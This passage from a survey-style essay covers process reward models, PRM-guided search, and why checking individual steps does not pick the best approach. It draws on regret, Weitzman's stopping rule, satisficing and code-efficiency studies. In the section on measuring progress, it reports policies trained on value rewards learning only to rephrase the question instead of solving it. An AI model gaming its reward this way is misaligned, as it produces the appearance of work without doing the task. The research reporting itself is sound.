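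This rate matters because a search guided by correctness treats all correct steps alike. Suppose a share c of the correct steps at each point keep the solution on track, and the search picks a correct step at random. Its chance of still being on track after n steps is cⁿ, which is about 95% after five steps if c is 0.99, but 12.5% after three if c is 0.5. When the labels nearly always match, most of the steps left after a scorer rejects the incorrect ones are useful.

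Useless steps also differ in how much harm they do. An unnecessary line in the solution to a word problem wastes a little effort, but the model can ignore it and carry on. In the Game of 24, each step uses up two numbers that the player can't get back. Correctness is therefore a particularly poor guide when steps are hard to undo, as when an agent spends a budget or deletes a file.

The overlap on GSM8K may also help explain why the ORM that Uesato and colleagues trained on final answers behaved like a step checker. If correct steps nearly always lead to correct answers, a model that learns to predict success will give much the same scores as one that learns to find errors.

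The agreement rate depends on the model writing the steps as well as the task. A stronger player would write fewer losing moves, so its labels would match more often. The GSM8K figure also relies on GPT-4's labels for which steps help. In a check on 116 solutions, GPT-4's labels matched those of each of three human labellers 86% or 87% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 88% to 91% of the time. And the comparison covers only two tasks and one small model.

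Still, a developer could label a sample of steps for both soundness and usefulness before deciding whether a correctness checker is enough. This would be harder for a task like the iron review, because no program can list all the good reviews, so someone would have to judge which steps helped.

### Good steps that the completer cannot finish

V and Q are values for a particular policy. If that policy can't finish a good route, the route gets a low value. For example, OpenAI's generator correctly simplified tan 100° + 4 sin 100° in about 0.1% of its attempts. Suppose a first line that picks the right identity raises the chance of success tenfold, to 1%. If the generator completes the solution eight times from that line, all eight attempts will fail 92% of the time. In those cases, the line would be labeled 0, the same as a line that leads nowhere.

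Wang and colleagues found that larger completers produced better labels, and that a completer did noticeably worse on questions it hadn't seen in training. *Athena* (2025) notes that a hard label depends on the number of completions, the problem's difficulty and the completer's ability, so it keeps only the labels on which a weak and a strong completer agree. This removes many unreliable labels, but it would also remove the label on a good step from which only the strong completer can finish the solution.

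The same dependence affects models that learn value without sampled completions. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models to predict the final score from every point in a response. Given only the first half of each of two responses, an ordinary reward model was usually little better than chance at predicting which would turn out better. The largest of the new models was right 88.9% of the time. But Nikulkov cautions that the score a model gives a partial response reflects the expected result for whatever policy continues it, not the quality of the text so far.

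Another definition avoids the problem by basing a step's value on whether *any* continuation reaches the right answer. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) uses this definition. A program can calculate this value exactly for the Game of 24, which has few possible moves. For most tasks nobody can list every continuation, so a model has to estimate the value.

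### Measuring progress with a different model

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that a step's reward should be its progress, measured with a different policy from the one in training. This policy, which they call the *prover*, continues from the points before and after the step, and the reward is the change in its success rate.

Setlur and colleagues prefer progress to value because a reward based on value can credit a step that does nothing. If a prover can solve a problem 90% of the time and the policy restates the question, the value is still 0.9, so the restatement earns a reward of 0.9 based on value but 0 based on progress. When they trained on value with strong provers, the policies learned only to rephrase the question and never solved it.

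*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) supports this choice in theory. It proves that progress under any policy can serve as an optimal step reward, while rewarding value can give worse results. The addition rule from earlier suggests why. The progress figures for a solution add up to its result minus a fixed starting value, so ranking complete solutions by total progress gives the same order as ranking them by result. Values don't cancel this way, and a policy can increase their total by writing more steps.

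Progress also affects which partial solutions a search explores. Suppose one step lowers a partial solution's chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55, and another step raises a different solution's chance from 0.30 to 0.50. Ranking them by value puts the first ahead, even though its latest step made success less likely. Setlur and colleagues instead rank by value plus a multiple of progress, which favours the solution that is improving. If the estimates were exact and the search had to stop there, the solution at 0.55 would be the better choice. But they argue that a search that can explore only a limited number of partial solutions should explore steps that make progress, especially early on, when the right approach is unclear.

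They give three reasons for choosing a prover carefully:

- If the prover is the policy itself, standard reinforcement learning already takes its progress into account, so adding it as a reward changes nothing.
- If the prover is very weak, it fails both before and after almost every step, so nearly all progress figures are close to zero.
- If the prover is very strong, it succeeds both before and after almost every step, and the figures are again close to zero.

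A prover of intermediate strength works best, and one way to get one is to give the original policy several attempts. If the policy succeeds with probability Q and an exact check picks out any correct answer, then K attempts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ. Suppose the policy succeeds 10% of the time after one step and 30% after another, a gap of 20 points. With four attempts, the success rates rise to 34% and 76%, and the gap widens to 42 points. With 32 attempts, they rise to 97% and nearly 100%, and the gap shrinks to 3 points.

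Experiments on MATH fit this pattern. For a policy with 2 billion parameters, a prover with four attempts guided the search better than one with two or 32. A prover can even be weaker than the policy. When the policy had 27 billion parameters, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than the 27-billion-parameter model itself. Setlur and colleagues think the smaller model distinguished more clearly between the larger model's steps. (They also trained policies on progress rewards, with gains that a later section covers.)

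A prover reduces the problem of unfinished routes but doesn't remove it. If the policy fails after every step, a somewhat stronger prover can show which steps were promising. But a route that the prover can't finish either will still look bad. A prover that differs greatly from the policy may also favour routes that the policy can't carry out. The theory of Setlur and colleagues therefore requires that the prover's ranking of steps not conflict too much with the policy's.

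### Scores are least reliable early on

The Game of 24 has only three steps, and its scorers learned from 90,000 solutions to the same kind of puzzle. Longer and more varied problems are harder. Cinquin and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and the PRM made for it on 23 sets of problems. They compared best-of-N, which picked the best of eight complete solutions, with several searches that used the PRM to choose among partial solutions.

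| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of eight complete solutions | 72.7% |
| Beam search, keeping four partial solutions | 71.9% |
| Majority vote among eight solutions | 71.4% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |

None of the searches beat best-of-N, although they generated considerably more text. The small differences between best-of-N and the two best searches were not statistically significant. Choosing the best of 20 candidates for each step did no better than choosing the best of six, so a lack of candidates alone doesn't explain the result.

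The PRM's scores were less informative early in a solution. Their correlation with whether the answer was correct was about 0.5 near the end and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. These early steps often determine which approach a solution takes. A search therefore has to rely on the PRM's scores most when they are least informative, while best-of-N can wait until every solution is finished to use them. Consistent with this, the search with the best average rank was Monte Carlo tree search, which used only the scores of finished solutions.

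Cinquin and colleagues attribute the decline to the PRM's difficulty in working out which steps deserve credit. But some decline would occur even with a perfect PRM, because more remains undecided at the start of a solution than at the end. The best-of-N results are clearer evidence against the PRM. At least one of the eight solutions was right 79.8% of the time on average, but the PRM's choice was right only 72.7% of the time. Cinquin and colleagues tested only one model with one PRM, so their results alone can't show how general the problem is.

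*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) confirms the problem with other models and offers a partial solution. The study tested two small generators with a different PRM on four sets of mathematics problems. Ordinary PRM-guided search again failed to beat best-of-N consistently. On MATH-500 with 16 solutions, for example, one generator reached 72.4% with the search and 75.2% with best-of-N.

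Joo and Klabjan explain this mathematically. A PRM's score is the true value plus some error, and a search keeps the candidates with the highest scores. If most candidates are bad, one of them is more likely to get a high score by luck and displace a good one. Generating more candidates helps only if it adds enough good ones to make up for the extra bad ones. The losses also build up, because the search can't recover a route once it has discarded every partial solution that follows it. If the search has a 5% chance of losing every good route at each step, it has about a 40% chance of losing them all within ten steps.

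A process reward model (PRM) tends to make similar errors on similar text, so a group of near-copies may all have inflated scores. A proposed remedy, maximin search, keeps partial solutions that score well but differ from one another, so one error is less likely to eliminate every good route.

Maximin search was best or tied for best in 14 of 16 settings, and it needed no further training. In the MATH-500 example above, it raised accuracy from 72.4% to 76.8%. With the other generator and 64 solutions, it reached 70.2%, compared with 66.4% for the ordinary search and 65.8% for best-of-N. It was also less sensitive to errors in the scores. When the researchers added a large amount of random noise, the ordinary search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%.

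The average improvement over the ordinary search, 17% to 35%, sounds larger than these examples suggest because it is a relative figure. Two of the four problem sets also contain only 30 problems each, so one more correct answer can be a large relative gain. Maximin search measures similarity using the PRM's internal representation of the text, so two partial solutions that count as different may still use the same approach.

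## Why sound steps do not pick out the best approach

Some of the searches in the previous section failed because their scorers made mistakes. Suppose instead that a supervisor checks every step of an AI system's work and never makes a mistake. The finished work could still be much worse than what another approach would have produced. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Many tasks have several routes whose steps are all sound.
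2. These routes differ in the value of their results.
3. The soundness of a step does not depend on what other routes would have yielded.
4. Nothing else in the system ranks the routes.

If all four are true, the supervisor accepts whichever sound route the policy takes. The expected quality of the result is then the average quality of the routes the policy proposes, not the quality of the best one.

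In the iron review example, suppose a review that pools all the participants is worth 60 points out of 100 to the reader, and one that sorts them by iron level is worth 90. If the policy pools 80% of the time and sorts 20% of the time, its reviews average 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 90 = 66 points.

Strictly speaking, the average should cover only the routes that pass the check, and it can be lower. Sorting the participants takes more steps, so errors are more likely. If half of the sorted reviews contain an error, and the policy starts from scratch whenever the supervisor finds one, only one in nine accepted reviews will be sorted. The average accepted review is then worth about 63 points. The check was still worth doing because it kept out the faulty reviews, but it also increased the share of reviews that took the easier route.

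### Marking down the choice of route

One possible objection to the first premise is that choosing an approach is itself a step. If the policy writes "I will pool all the participants" and the supervisor marks that line as bad, not every step in the pooled review is sound.

But it is hard to see how the line proposing to pool the participants could be unsound, because a plan isn't a conclusion and so can't be false or fail to follow from the context. The policy could instead write "Pooling is the best way to answer this question", which is a false claim. To discover that it is false, though, the supervisor has to think of another way to answer the question, which goes beyond checking the step. Many solutions also begin without stating their approach.

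The objection therefore limits the argument but does not defeat it. A supervisor can mark down a route that looks bad on its own, as the PRM800K labellers did with obvious dead ends, though a decent but second-best route will usually pass.

A formal proof can pass a check of every step and still be needlessly complicated. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) observe in *ProofOptimizer* that AI provers rewarded only for correctness write correct but convoluted proofs, with redundant steps and heavy automation where something simple would do. Lean accepted one system's proof of the first problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, although it ran to 4,357 lines and was 16 times as long as the informal version.

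Gu and colleagues trained a model to rewrite such proofs, keeping the shortest version that Lean still accepted. Over several rounds, the average length of 75 proofs of university competition problems fell from 1,468 tokens to 811. For 194 proofs of easier problems, it fell from 334 to 75. Some of the reduction came from trimming within the same route, so the figures don't measure differences between routes alone. But they show that a perfect step checker can give the same verdict on very different proofs of the same theorem.

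### Tasks where every valid route gives the same answer

The second premise is false for some tasks. Both routes through the fraction problem end at 14, so neither result is better if the reader only wants the numerator. The argument fails for such tasks, which include much of the school mathematics on which researchers first tested process supervision.

The first premise may fail there too. In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) note that most problems in MATH-500 have only one approach, with three or four steps on average. They had a language model check whether each of 64 solutions per problem contained all the essential steps of a reference solution. Even a model with half a billion parameters produced a valid plan for most problems. Larger models were much better at carrying out the plan without mistakes, but only somewhat better at planning. Qin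 and colleagues suspect that planning is much harder in advanced competitions.

A policy can be more likely to reach the same answer by one route than by another. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, collected 4,895 hard problems, each with one solution by a person and one by a model, and extracted the strategies from each solution. They gave two small models one strategy at a time as a hint and measured how often the models solved the problem. The frequency of a strategy in the solutions was a poor guide to how much it helped. In geometry, for example, people favoured extra constructions and symmetry, while models favoured coordinates. Hints to set up coordinates tended to work better when they came from a model's solution, while hints about similar or congruent figures tended to work better when they came from a person's.

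If a supervisor checks every attempt to the end, though, a route the policy can't finish wastes attempts but doesn't make the accepted answer worse.

Whether the routes differ in value also depends on what the reader wants. Gu and colleagues shortened one competition proof from 1,097 tokens to 76. The two versions are equally good for someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true, but the short one is probably much better for someone who wants to understand the proof. Shortening the proofs also had practical benefits. It made 28% of them run at least one and a half times as fast, and a model trained on the shortened proofs did 2% better on a standard test than one trained on the originals.

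### Labels that compare

The third premise follows from the definition of soundness. Every label on the pooled review would stay the same even if the sorted review had found something quite different.

But supervisors can use other labels. Value estimates, for example, could rank two approaches from their opening steps if the policy writes both openings and the estimates are reliable that early.

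Labels can also compare steps directly. *FaithMed* (2026) describes a method for training models to answer medical questions from evidence they look up. A judge scores each step against written criteria, such as how well the model appraises what it has found. The method then compares that score with the scores of alternative steps taken in a similar situation, and rewards the steps that score higher. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) applies criteria to a programming agent's whole attempt at a task. When two attempts both succeed, the one with cleaner and more disciplined work can score higher.

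Systems like these make the third premise false, but the conclusion may still be true. Both methods compare how well the work was done, and a model can pool the participants very carefully. The criteria would favour the sorted review only if they covered what the reader gains from the result. A comparative label also can't reward an approach that the policy never tries.

### What training already favours

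The objection to the fourth premise is more serious. Training has already favoured some routes over others, so the policy doesn't choose blindly. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment that sorted models' answers into different patterns of reasoning before and after reinforcement learning on checkable results. The training mainly moved the models towards patterns with high success rates, while the success rate within each pattern sometimes hardly changed.

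A policy trained this way has in effect compared many approaches on past problems, and a supervisor who checks only its steps still benefits from those comparisons. If the reward measured everything that matters and the new task resembles the old ones, the policy's usual approach may be close to the best. The objection therefore shows that the argument fails for those tasks.

There is some evidence that the effect has limits. Qin and colleagues studied the same kind of training in small models and found that it improved execution more than planning. The trained models solved none of the test problems that the original model had failed in every attempt.

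Training also can't favour a quality that the reward leaves out. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) points out that a right-or-wrong check gives every correct solution the same reward. Even so, training greatly reduced the variety of correct solutions. No frontier model in the study used the equivalent of more than 1.5 different solutions, on tasks with up to 355.

*Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) tested which solution models give when a logic puzzle has several correct ones. On puzzles with six, a model's most common solution made up 58% to 72% of its valid answers, compared with the 26% expected if it chose evenly. That solution was often the one a simple search would find first. The search starts with the item that has the fewest options, tries values in the order the puzzle lists them, and stops at the first complete solution. When Hou and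 Tang reversed the listed order, the models' answers shifted accordingly.

The solutions to these puzzles are equally good, so favouring one does no harm. But if models choose routes this way on tasks where the results differ in quality, they will tend to report a route because it came first. Asking a second model may not help much, since pairs of models had the same favourite on 63% to 81% of the puzzles in the main set.

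The models could still find the other solutions. When an added clue left only one solution, they gave it at least 95% of the time on average. Randomising how the puzzle was presented also made their answers much more varied and lowered validity by at most three percentage points. A developer can therefore get more routes to compare with little loss of validity, at least on puzzles like these.

### Regret

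The *regret* of a route is the value of the best available route minus the value of that route. In the iron example, the pooled review has a regret of 90 − 60 = 30 points and the sorted review has none. A policy that pools 80% of the time has an expected regret of 24 points.

Regret is closely related to *opportunity cost*, the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. The opportunity cost of the pooled review is 90 points. The review delivers 60 points, so its regret is 30.

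With more than two routes, the expected regret depends on how widely their values vary. Suppose the values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a judge can pick the best of N routes. With two routes, the better one is above their average by half the gap between them. That gap averages 11.3 points, so picking the better route gains about 5.6 points over the average. For more routes, a table from the University of Washington gives the expected maximum in standard deviations above the mean, such as 1.03 for four routes and 1.42 for eight.

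| Routes compared | Gain over the average route, perfect judge | Gain, judge with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 points | 2.8 points |
| 4 | 10.3 points | 5.1 points |
| 8 | 14.2 points | 7.1 points |
| 16 | 17.7 points | 8.8 points |
| 32 | 20.7 points | 10.3 points |

The middle column is also the expected regret of a system that picks one of the N routes at random. Each doubling of N adds less than the one before, but going from one route to two adds more than half a standard deviation.

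The last column is for an imperfect judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the true values. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that under these assumptions the gain is the correlation times the standard deviation times the expected maximum. At 0.5, the judge recovers half of the possible gain, because a route it scores one standard deviation above the mean is, on average, only half a standard deviation above the mean in true value. Given two routes, it picks the better one two thirds of the time.

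The formula also applies to a supervisor who only checks steps. If all the routes are sound, a perfect step checker scores them equally. The choice among them is then random, and the gain is zero however many routes there are. If the checker gives slightly higher scores to steps that are easy to check, and routes with more of those steps tend to be worse, the correlation is negative and the chosen route will be worse than average.

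Real gains are likely to be smaller than these. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses the same formula as a baseline and finds that model judges fall short of it, partly because they use coarse scales and give many candidates the same score. The formula also assumes that a higher score always means a higher expected value. *Whether or Where?* (2026) examines cases where this is false for the highest scores, such as when flaws in the scorer inflate some responses' scores. Adding candidates then makes one of those responses more likely to be chosen, so the true quality of the chosen response can fall.

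The routes must also be different. If a policy writes eight drafts that follow only two routes, comparing them tests only two routes. Outcome training narrows the range of routes, so it can make regret look small. The eight drafts may all be about equally good while a much better route, which the policy rarely proposes, goes untried.

### When to stop looking

The arithmetic so far has left out the time that comparison takes. Producing a second iron review takes computing time, and judging it takes the supervisor's time. At some point, the likely benefit of another comparison no longer justifies the time it takes.

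In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out where that point is. He imagines Pandora facing a set of closed boxes, each containing an unknown reward. She has to pay to open each box, can stop whenever she likes, and keeps the best reward she has found. Opening a box corresponds to trying a route and finding out what it is worth.

The solution gives each box a *reservation price* z. This is the value at which the expected improvement from opening the box just equals the cost c of opening it:

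c = E[max(0, x − z)]

where x is the unknown reward. Pandora should open the box with the highest reservation price first, and stop once her best reward exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. (This version leaves out delays, which Weitzman also allows for.)

Suppose that route values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each look subtracts 0.02 from the value the supervisor ends up with. If the best route so far is worth z, the next one beats it with probability 1 − z, and by (1 − z)/2 on average when it does. The expected gain from another look is therefore (1 − z)²/2. The reservation value is the z at which this gain equals 0.02, which is 0.8. The supervisor should keep looking until a route worth at least 0.8 turns up.

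| Cost of a look | Stop at | Average number of looks | Average value found | Value minus total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.6 |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

The second and last columns match because, as Weitzman points out, a box's reservation price equals the value of an optimal search through an unlimited supply of identical boxes.

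A supervisor who accepts the first sound route follows the policy in the bottom row, which is right if a look costs 0.5, 25 times the cost in the example. At a cost of 0.02, taking the first route yields 0.48 after costs, while the stopping rule yields 0.80. The cost of comparison therefore justifies some regret, but it justifies accepting the first route only when the cost of a look is very high or the routes hardly differ.

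The stopping rule also does better than a fixed number of attempts, because it stops early after a good candidate and continues after a run of poor ones. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) shows that the best of N candidates has an average value of N/(N + 1) on this scale. With 0.02 deducted for each attempt, the best fixed number is six, which yields an average of about 0.74.

A similar method works with language models. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each response to a prompt as a box whose contents a reward model can score. Because the distribution of scores is unknown in advance, their method estimates the stopping point as it generates responses, tending to overestimate it at first. It matched the scores of best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer responses.

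The stopping rule is little help, though, if the scores don't reflect what the steps are worth. Cinquin and colleagues used the same rule to decide how many candidates to sample for each step of a mathematical solution, using scores from a PRM. Accuracy averaged 70.5% or 71.4%, depending on how they set the cost, compared with 72.7% for the best of eight complete solutions.

### Which route to try first

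When routes differ in kind, the supervisor also has to decide which to try first, and the best first choice may not be the one with the highest expected payoff. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop either or both of two technologies, alpha and omega, but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and is equally likely to save 100 or 55. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. The company should start with omega, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker and safer, and has the higher expected saving.

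Starting with omega is better because alpha remains available if omega fails, while a success with omega ends the search. At an interest rate of 10% per period, the reservation prices are about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha. An approach's reservation price depends only on the rewards above it, so it doesn't matter how far below it the other rewards fall. The advantage is small here, with an expected value of 56.3 from starting with omega and 55.9 from starting with alpha. But a supervisor who approves whichever approach looks most likely to give a decent result would never try omega first.

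This reasoning works only if the company can try one route and then fall back on the other. Weitzman lists several other simplifications: the rewards are independent, the searcher opens one box at a time, and nobody can abandon a project halfway. An AI system can easily write several drafts in parallel or drop one that is going badly, and one draft often reveals something about the next.

In Weitzman's problem, Pandora also can't take a box without opening it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, drops this restriction and finds that doing so can change both the order in which she opens boxes and when she stops. A supervisor who approves an approach before anyone has tried it is taking an unopened box. This saves the effort of trying the approach first, but it may turn out worse than it seemed.

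### Satisficing

The idea of stopping at a good enough option is older than Weitzman's rule. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon argued that people facing complex decisions cannot compare every option. They set an *aspiration level*, look at options one at a time, and take the first that meets it. Simon later named this *satisficing*. His examples include a chess player who looks for a good move instead of the best one, and someone selling a house who accepts the first offer above a set price.

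*Search and Satisficing* (Dean, 2017) shows that satisficing is the best strategy under assumptions much like those in the uniform example. The right aspiration level is Weitzman's reservation price, which falls as looking takes more effort and rises as the options get more varied, but doesn't depend on how many options there are.

People only partly follow this. Dean describes an experiment in which participants chose among amounts of money written as arithmetic in words, such as "four plus eight minus four". With ten short sums, they missed the largest amount 7% of the time. With 40 long ones, they missed it 65% of the time and lost $7.12 on average. Their estimated aspiration levels fell when the sums were harder to work out, as the theory predicts, but rose when there were more sums, which the theory does not predict.

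Simon doubted that people usually know how much time or money a search takes or how good the remaining options are. He suggested that they instead raise their aspiration level when good options are easy to find and lower it when they are not. A house seller might start with a high price and lower it as disappointing offers come in. Kalayci and colleagues' method does something similar for language models.

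Accepting the first sound route resembles satisficing, except that it sets a threshold for soundness rather than for payoff. Simon explains satisficing by comparison with linear programming, a method for planning under constraints, where a feasible plan meets all the constraints and an optimal plan is the best of the feasible ones. He points out that a planner can get an acceptable plan without searching for the optimum by adding a minimum payoff to the constraints. Requiring only soundness sets no such minimum, so a sound route can lead to a result of almost any value.

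A supervisor could add the missing constraint by requiring, say, that an iron review be worth at least 80 points to the reader. The pooled review would then fail even though its steps are sound, and the policy would have to try again. If the policy sorts the participants in one attempt out of five and makes no errors, it would need five attempts on average. But the supervisor would also need a way to tell a review worth 90 points from one worth 60.

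## How much the choice of approach changes the result

The values of 60 and 90 points for the two iron reviews were only an illustration, and the gap between real approaches could be much smaller or larger. A clean measurement would vary only the approach, keep the quality of execution the same, and compare the results.

Suppose a program has to find two numbers in a list that add up to a given total. It could try every pair, or it could go through the list once, checking whether the number needed to complete the total is already in a lookup table and, if not, adding the current number to the table. For a list of 1,000 numbers, trying every pair takes up to 499,500 additions, while the table takes up to 1,000 lookups. If the same programmer writes both programs without mistakes and runs them on the same computer, the difference in running time is due to the choice of approach.

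Few studies come close to measuring how much the choice of approach changes the result. Some give one model several plans and compare the resulting programs, but many of the plans are simply wrong, so a careful step checker could have rejected them. Others compare only correct work, but different models or people produced it, so skill in carrying out a plan varies along with the plan. None of these studies isolates the effect of process supervision, which would require comparing a system whose supervisor checks only the steps with the same system under a supervisor who also compares approaches.

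### Searching over plans

A language model that makes many attempts at a programming problem often writes nearly the same program each time. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, tried to overcome this by making the model vary its plans. Their method, PlanSearch, works as follows:

1. The model lists some observations about the problem, usually three to six.
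2. The method forms every set of up to two observations, including the empty set.
3. The model derives new observations from each set, and the method again forms every set of up to two.
4. The model writes a plan in ordinary language from each combination. It then supposes that the plan is wrong, criticises it and writes another.
5. The model turns each plan into pseudocode and then into a Python program.

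Four observations can form 11 sets of at most two observations (1 + 4 + 6). If each set leads to four more observations, there are 121 combinations and 242 plans, two for each combination. In practice, PlanSearch usually produced 300 to 400 programs per problem. Many of the observations may be false, because their purpose is only to make the model consider different ideas.

The researchers tested PlanSearch on recent competition problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. They measured *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k programs passes all the tests.

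| Model | One attempt | 200 repeated attempts | 200 attempts with PlanSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 55.6% | 77.0% |
| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 60.6% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4% | 53.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0% | 53.3% | 64.9% |
| o1-mini | 69.5% | 90.8% | 91.3% |

The paper's summary compares 77.0% for PlanSearch with 60.6% for repeated sampling and 41.4% for a single attempt, but these figures come from three different models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, PlanSearch raised the figure from 55.6% to 77.0%. Much of that gain didn't need the elaborate search, since the model reached 70.2% when it wrote a plan in one response and the program in another.

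PlanSearch hardly helped o1-mini, the only model in the table that reasoned at length before answering. Most leading models now do this, so the large gains for the other models are mainly of historical interest.

A high pass@200 is useful only if there is a way to pick out the program that works, and here the tests provide one. For several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, PlanSearch lowered the success rate of a single attempt, because a more varied set of plans contains more bad ones. But filtering out programs that failed the few example tests supplied with each problem let PlanSearch reach 77.1% with 20 submissions.

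### Holding the coder fixed

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating the effect of the plan, because the same model wrote all the code. GPT-4o-mini wrote five plans for each of 75 problems, then 25 programs from each plan. The success rates for individual plans clustered near 0% and 100%, so the result depended much more on the plan than on chance variation in the code.

The results were closer to the pattern expected if only the plan mattered than to the one expected if only the code mattered. On a problem that the model solves 40% of the time, if only the plan mattered, two of the five plans would always succeed and three would always fail. The average plan would then have a regret of 60 points, meaning that its success rate would be 60 points below the best plan's. If only the code mattered, every plan would succeed about 40% of the time, and choosing among them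 would gain nothing.

The experiment left out problems that GPT-4o-mini always or never solved, so it overstates how much the plan matters across all problems. A plan that fails 25 times out of 25 probably contains a mistake, so the experiment shows the value of having a correct plan rather than the best of several correct ones.

*Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) used plans written by experts. The plans were editorials, the explanations that programming contests often publish of how to solve each problem. The researchers collected 83 problems with their editorials and official tests. For each problem, they had each of 19 models write one program without a plan, one with the model's own plan, and one with the expert's.

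| Model | No plan | Own plan | Expert's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 models | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 45.8% | 72.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 21.7% | 30.1% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |

Replacing a model's own plan with the expert's raised its success rate by an average of 14.6 percentage points. GPT-5 failed on 31.3% of the problems with its own plan and 16.9% with the expert's, so the expert's plan removed nearly half of its failures, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the average model, the expert's plan removed only about a fifth of the failures, and the rest remained even though the model had a correct method to follow. Among these models, the plan accounted for a larger share of the stronger models' failures.

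These figures only roughly measure the effect of the approach. An editorial can also explain details that make the program easier to write, so some of the improvement may come from better execution. But editorials assume that the reader knows the standard techniques, which may be why DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better with its own plans.

Hadhoud and colleagues also gave three models plans written by other, mostly stronger models. Every combination did at least as well as the coding model did with its own plan, and many did much better. In some cases, a weaker model carried out a stronger model's plan more successfully than the stronger model did itself.

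### Wrong plans and slow plans

To find out what was wrong with the plans, the researchers asked an experienced competitive programmer to examine 22 of them, half by GPT-5 and half by DeepSeek-R1. Fifteen were correct, and 12 of these led to programs that passed. None of the seven incorrect plans led to a program that passed. Five used the wrong algorithm, and the other two had a sound idea but would take too long to run.

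A step checker should be able to reject the five wrong algorithms, because each relies on something false. The slow plans are more like the pooled iron review. One, by DeepSeek-R1, was to count overlapping border cells between shapes on a grid by scanning the whole grid for each position, although the number of border cells grows only with the grid's height plus its width. On a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, that means examining a million cells for each position instead of a few thousand. Each count would be correct, but the program would probably miss the time limit.

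Hadhoud and colleagues then had Gemini 3 Pro judge the plans of all 19 models. Its verdict on whether a plan was correct had matched the human expert's in 18 of the 22 cases. A wrong algorithm was the most common fault for most models. The Claude models were an exception, with a larger share of plans that were correct but too slow.

These contests impose a time limit, so a program that is too slow fails. Ordinary software development may have no such limit, and a program that passes its tests may be used no matter how slow it is.

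### Programs that pass every test but run slowly

Early comparisons found large differences in speed between correct programs. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (Chen et al., 2025) cites the benchmark EffiBench, in which GPT-4's programs took on average 3.12 times as long to run as human solutions. It also notes that systems that accept a program once it passes its tests don't measure its running time. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that a later version of the benchmark, EffiBench-X, covered six programming languages and found models still consistently less efficient than human experts, with larger gaps in Java, C++ and Go than in Python, Ruby and JavaScript.

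Some such benchmarks do not reliably detect a better approach. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) found that solutions supplied as examples of fast code often ran little or no faster than the ordinary ones. If the test inputs are small, for instance, trying every pair of numbers may take about as long as using a lookup table. Such a benchmark could make the choice of approach look unimportant when it would matter a great deal on real data.

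In a more recent study, *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026), 13 models wrote programs in seven languages for 99 problems from the practice site LeetCode and ten heavier computing tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 99.7% of the LeetCode problems and all the heavier tasks, and no other model's programs were significantly faster. On problems that GPT-6 Astra and another model both solved, the other model's correct programs took 1.1 to 1.6 times as long to run on LeetCode and 1.2 to 3.6 times as long on the heavier tasks.

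The typical gap on LeetCode is probably smaller, because the researchers chose problems on which people's accepted solutions differed most in speed. The study included no human solutions, so it can't show whether all 13 models missed a much faster method. Running time also depends on details of the code, so only part of the gap is due to the choice of algorithm.

The results show that comparing programs from different models can help even when one model is the strongest overall. For each problem, language and measure (running time, memory or energy), Rua and colleagues identified the best correct program by any model. GPT-6 Astra wrote 17.6% of the best programs for the heavier tasks, more than any other model. On LeetCode, no model wrote more than 12.0%. A developer using only the strongest model would therefore usually have missed the best of the 13 programs, though perhaps often by a small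 margin.

### Speeding up existing software

Large software projects leave much more room for different approaches than small programming problems do. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) collected 498 cases in which an expert had made a widely used Python library faster. An AI agent got the library as it was before the expert's change, along with a slow task, and had to speed up the task without breaking the library's tests.

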